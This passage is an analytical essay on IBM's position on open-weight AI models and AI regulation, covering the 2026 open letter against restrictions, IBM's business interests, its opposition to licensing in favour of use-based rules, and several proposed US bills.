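That conflict became concrete in the summer of 2026. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) described growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models, both to address national security risks and to counter the popularity of Chinese ones. On 24 July, IBM and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter against such restrictions. The original signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also include Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X.

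The signatories repeated much of IBM's economic case. They wrote that open weights let companies use small, cheap models for ordinary tasks and save the most powerful ones for hard problems. They argued that this creates competition among model makers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers, and protects customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also claimed that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, but conceded that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

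They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to help train another. They wanted the law to deal with unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, called them the closed-model leaders "who would gain most from a crackdown". OpenAI had signed by the next day. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, but not Anthropic.

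The number of signatories is some evidence of how unpopular restrictions would be in the industry, but weak evidence of how committed the signatories are to openness, since the letter does not require any of them to publish a model. The AI Alliance had asked for more in 2025, when it urged the government to prioritize open models in its purchasing wherever feasible. IBM's own filing did not ask for this preference.

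### What IBM gains

Critics object that IBM would profit if models became cheap, because it has no leading model and earns its money from the software and services around them. Economists call products that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements. When the price of one falls, buyers have more to spend on the other, so a company that saves $750,000 on tokens could spend some of that money on consulting.

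Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", even though it trains Granite, and that its role is to help companies use each model as economically as possible. At IBM's Think conference in 2026, he said that models must become interchangeable and that value is shifting to the platform that connects and governs them, according to theCUBE Research. IBM sells such a platform. Kovar (2026) reported in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* that growth in Red Hat's bookings had returned to the high teens as customers expanded their use of AI. IBM does not open-source all of its own AI models, according to Fortune (2025).

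IBM's motives explain why it makes the argument, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. A company can check whether an open model costs less by running one for a month and comparing the bills, and IBM's motives won't affect the result. They matter more where outsiders have to trust IBM's judgement. For instance, IBM designed and ran the chip test itself, though it did report that the closed model produced the better design. Its prediction about American influence deserves more suspicion because nobody can check it by comparing bills.

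IBM's interest also points to a gap in its argument, which is that a company could escape OpenAI's prices and become just as dependent on IBM. Krishna wants customers to avoid depending on a model's developer, but he also wants a layer of software between them and their models that decides which model does which job. Patience, discussing a similar Google product, observed that whoever makes that choice for customers "owns the customer relationship".

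Closed developers' claims deserve the same scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if the government restricted their free competitors, which is a reason to examine their warnings about open weights carefully but not to dismiss them. For example, it is true that nobody can recall a published model, even if closed developers profit from saying so. A company's interests also aren't always clear from what it sells. OpenAI and Google earn far more from closed models than from open ones, yet both signed the letter. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels* (2026) made a related point about the AI boom's biggest beneficiaries, some of which can profit whether or not open models spread. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to both open and closed developers.

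## IBM's opposition to AI licences and controls on model weights

IBM opposes AI licensing, which would require developers to get a government's permission before building or releasing certain models. Its main reason is that if open models help small companies compete, a rule that only large companies can afford to follow would undo some of that benefit.

IBM opposes mandatory outside audits as well as licences, but it accepts liability and export controls on chips. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, and export controls limit what a company may send abroad. A government could also require developers to register their models, test them and report the results, or let an outside auditor check their work. None of these requirements stops a release by itself, but if a regulator can forbid a release because of a bad test result, the developer in effect needs a licence.

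### From "potentially, yes" to no

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. He wanted a new agency to license the most capable systems and be able to revoke those licences. The agency could set the threshold by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, or by what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Altman preferred the second method and wanted to exempt start-ups, researchers and open-source developers whose models fell below the threshold.

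In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) asked instead for "precision regulation", or rules on particular uses of AI that are strictest where the risk to people is greatest. She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes differ because they are based on what each product is for rather than on the wrench.

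She was less definite in person and did not oppose licensing. When Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she replied "some of them potentially, yes" and returned to the need to define risks. She told him she didn't think a new agency was necessary, but later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one. Graham was pressing her for a one-word answer, and she may have been thinking of risky uses rather than powerful models.

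Montgomery also did not oppose licensing three weeks later, when Senator Richard Durbin asked her in writing which regulations IBM supported. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she listed seven measures, and the list included neither a licence nor an objection to one.

IBM had settled its position by 10 October 2023, when Inquirer Business published Krishna's article *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). The article set out three principles: governments should regulate the risks of AI and not its algorithms, hold those who create and deploy AI accountable, and support open innovation without creating a licensing regime. A September proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, for a licensing regime of their own may explain the firmer line. IBM has kept to the three principles since, and the Daily Tribune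 (2025) quoted a company official repeating them in April 2025.

### The case against licences

Krishna argued that licences would raise costs, put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players". The reasoning is that much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If the tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $2 million per model, they would add 20 per cent to the cost of a $10 million model but only 0.2 per cent to that of a $1 billion model. A university laboratory that had fine-tuned someone else's model for $50,000 would give up.

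Exempting small developers, as Altman proposed, would protect university laboratories and remove much of the force of IBM's argument about costs. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress circulated in 2026, contains a similar exemption. According to ArcaMax, it would make developers publish safety frameworks only if they had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. But such exemptions would also let a small company publish a dangerous model without any check, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. Altman conceded that a threshold based on computing power would have to move as algorithms improved.

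IBM also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up shaping the rules. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023), Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, called stirring up fear of open source "a classic regulatory capture approach". He said Microsoft had done the same for decades to protect Windows and Office. IBM competes with Google and Microsoft, but people without its interests share the worry. Marcus, who favoured licences, told the senators that heavy rules could keep out small companies while achieving nothing, and Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate.

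Companies can shape any kind of rule to their advantage. IBM has lobbied for voluntary assessments and for a federal law that overrides state laws, both of which would save it money. Altman asked for the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. That might have suited OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had to follow the rules too.

IBM's better argument is that open developers cannot control later users. Altman wanted an agency that could revoke a licence, and Marcus wanted one that could "call things back". OpenAI could obey such an order by switching off a model, but a developer that had published its weights could not. A regulator would therefore have good reason to refuse that developer a licence in the first place. Licensing could then become a ban on powerful open models even if no legislator had voted for one.

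Rules that make developers answer for what others do with their models raise a similar problem. The AI Alliance pointed out that the same model can summarise a restaurant's menu or a patient's symptoms, with very different levels of risk. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* objected to making developers "micromanage" such uses.

IBM's objection that licensing could shield AI companies from liability is easier to meet, because a licence doesn't have to bring immunity. Hodson (2023), in *Now is the time for global collaboration on AI*, writing as IBM's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, warned governments against using licensing regimes to grant "broad exemptions from liability". A company sued over its model might tell the court that the government had approved the model. Krishna gave the example of Section 230, the American law that shields websites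 from liability for what their users post. A driving licence, by contrast, doesn't exempt drivers from paying for the damage they cause in a crash, and Congress could write the same principle into an AI law.

Krishna's favourite precedent, computer chips, also shows that governments sometimes regulate a technology by its capability when they think it dangerous enough. He wrote that governments have never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulate when, where and how people use them. This is true of invention, but the United States requires licences to export certain chips, and decides which ones partly by how powerful they are. IBM knows this, since its February 2025 filing on the AI Action Plan asked the government to clarify an exception for chips with low processing performance.

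### What IBM would have instead

Under IBM's approach, a bank that used Granite to help decide who gets a loan would have more duties than a restaurant with a chatbot. IBM, as the developer, would document the model and the data used to build it. The bank, as the deployer, would test its system for bias and tell applicants they were dealing with AI. If the system discriminated, the bank could not avoid existing lending law by blaming the software. The filing would reserve the closest attention for "consequential decisions" such as loan approvals, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It would add new rules only where existing law leaves a gap.

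IBM asked for stricter rules in 2023 than it does now. Montgomery told the Senate that companies "should be required to conduct impact assessments" for high-risk uses, studying how their systems could affect the public. In the 2025 filing, which she also signed, IBM said these assessments should be voluntary and opposed mandatory outside audits. It still listed disclosure of training datasets as a possible requirement. A disclosure rule would add little work for IBM, which already publishes a lot about Granite, and would be more of a burden for its secretive competitors.

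IBM's detailed proposals would also deliver less than the phrase "accountable, not immune to liability" suggests. At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested that a duty of care fits well with a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves, and Montgomery answered "that's exactly right". But in her written answers she asked for enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She also thought the courts could settle most questions of liability without a new framework. Injured people could still sue under existing law, but IBM was not proposing a new right to sue. In an October 2023 interview with Politico, Krishna acknowledged that his position exposed IBM to legal risk, but he thought the risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

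Since at least June 2023, IBM has wanted federal law to override state AI laws. It says the states define terms differently and impose conflicting duties, which is a real problem for a company that sells the same product in all fifty states. But combined with voluntary assessments, a federal override would replace some binding state rules with very few federal ones.

IBM asked the government to apply export controls to hardware but not to model weights or software. It suggested limiting how many AI chips certain countries could run together in one data centre or region. Chips are easier to control because customs officers can stop a shipment but not a download. This approach also suits IBM's plan to spread American open models abroad, since foreign developers could use any open model but would struggle to get enough chips to train a rival.

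### Dangers that rules on use cannot reach

Precision regulation works best when the deployer is an organisation that a regulator can find, such as a bank, hospital or employer. Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery at the hearing that it would not be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. A person who downloads a model to plan a crime will not file an impact assessment. The police may catch the person afterwards, but that would not undo the release of a virus.

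In a Sunday Times interview, Krishna told Armitage (2023) that the use of AI for bioterrorism and cyberattacks was "a good topic to worry about". But in *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery, Rossi and New advised governments to address the risks of foundation models through rules focused on deployers, who in the case of bioterrorism would be the terrorists themselves.

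Altman told Hirono that licences were meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. The RAND study that IBM cites suggests that the biological danger was small at that time. The debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) noted that Trump administration officials had dismissed AI's risks to national security for months before the announcement, and that their statements shifted markedly after it.

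In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an alternative to both licences and rules on use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He wanted the government to require safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. He also wanted export controls on powerful AI chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

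Amodei's position is closer to IBM's than the rivalry between the two companies suggests. Both want controls on chips and the same rules for open and closed models. In a December 2023 post quoted in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, IBM asked governments to regulate the application of AI "regardless of whether it is open or closed". But Amodei wants a model's capabilities to trigger rules, while IBM wants the way someone uses it to trigger them.

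IBM could fairly reply that the same test would be harder for an open model to pass, because the developer would have to show that the model was safe even after its safeguards were removed. This would benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models. But the added difficulty is justified, because the developer of an open model cannot correct a mistake after release.

IBM wrote in its 2025 filing that "novel regulatory approaches may be warranted at some point" for foundation models, although it thought untested solutions too risky. It did not say what evidence would persuade it, so the concession is hard to hold IBM to. A government that waited for a disaster before acting could not undo the release that caused it. IBM's principle of liability would give developers some reason to be careful before then, but it would deter small developers less, because they could lose only their own assets and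 could not pay for a catastrophe.

### Recent cases

In 2026 the US government was examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for risks to national security. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna said that such reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but not if the reviews became "a bloated bureaucracy". In the same interview, he praised banking regulators for looking at how banks use AI rather than treating it as a different technology.

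The two remarks are hard to reconcile completely, because a national security review examines the model before anyone knows who will use it. Krishna was accepting a form of testing if officials can only advise the developer, but a quick form of licensing if they can stop the release. His complaint about bureaucracy is about delay, which suggests that he objects more to the time government approval takes than to the principle of requiring it. That would be a softer position than IBM took in 2023.

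IBM signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act, and covers documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. It doesn't require permission before a release, so signing it was consistent with IBM's opposition to licences. Signing was less consistent with IBM's position that only uses should be regulated, since the code's duties apply to the model itself. But IBM conceded little by signing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token, training an 8-billion-weight Granite model on 12 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold.

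California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut down models under their control, and hire outside auditors. They would not have needed a licence or other approval from the state. The bill still conflicted with IBM's principles because it would have applied to models according to their cost and computing power and made audits compulsory.

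AI licensing fell out of favour for a while. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks instead. The idea of licensing has since returned to Congress. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

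Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. IBM rejected this kind of requirement in its 2023 statement, though Krishna's remark about quick reviews may have replaced that position.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. IBM's filing supports more transparency but opposes the audits. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and would let developers release a model unless the government stepped in, so it would not be a licensing regime in the ordinary sense. For an open model, the government would have to step in before the release, so a cautious developer would probably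 ask the government before releasing one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers fall short of a general licence but could intrude further into a company's research than one would. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability fits Krishna's principle of accountability better than Montgomery's view that existing law is mostly enough.

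IBM has wanted federal law to override stronger state laws for years, but none of the three would do so. The Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, included a clause that would have. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate model development. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the clause would make it do more harm than good.
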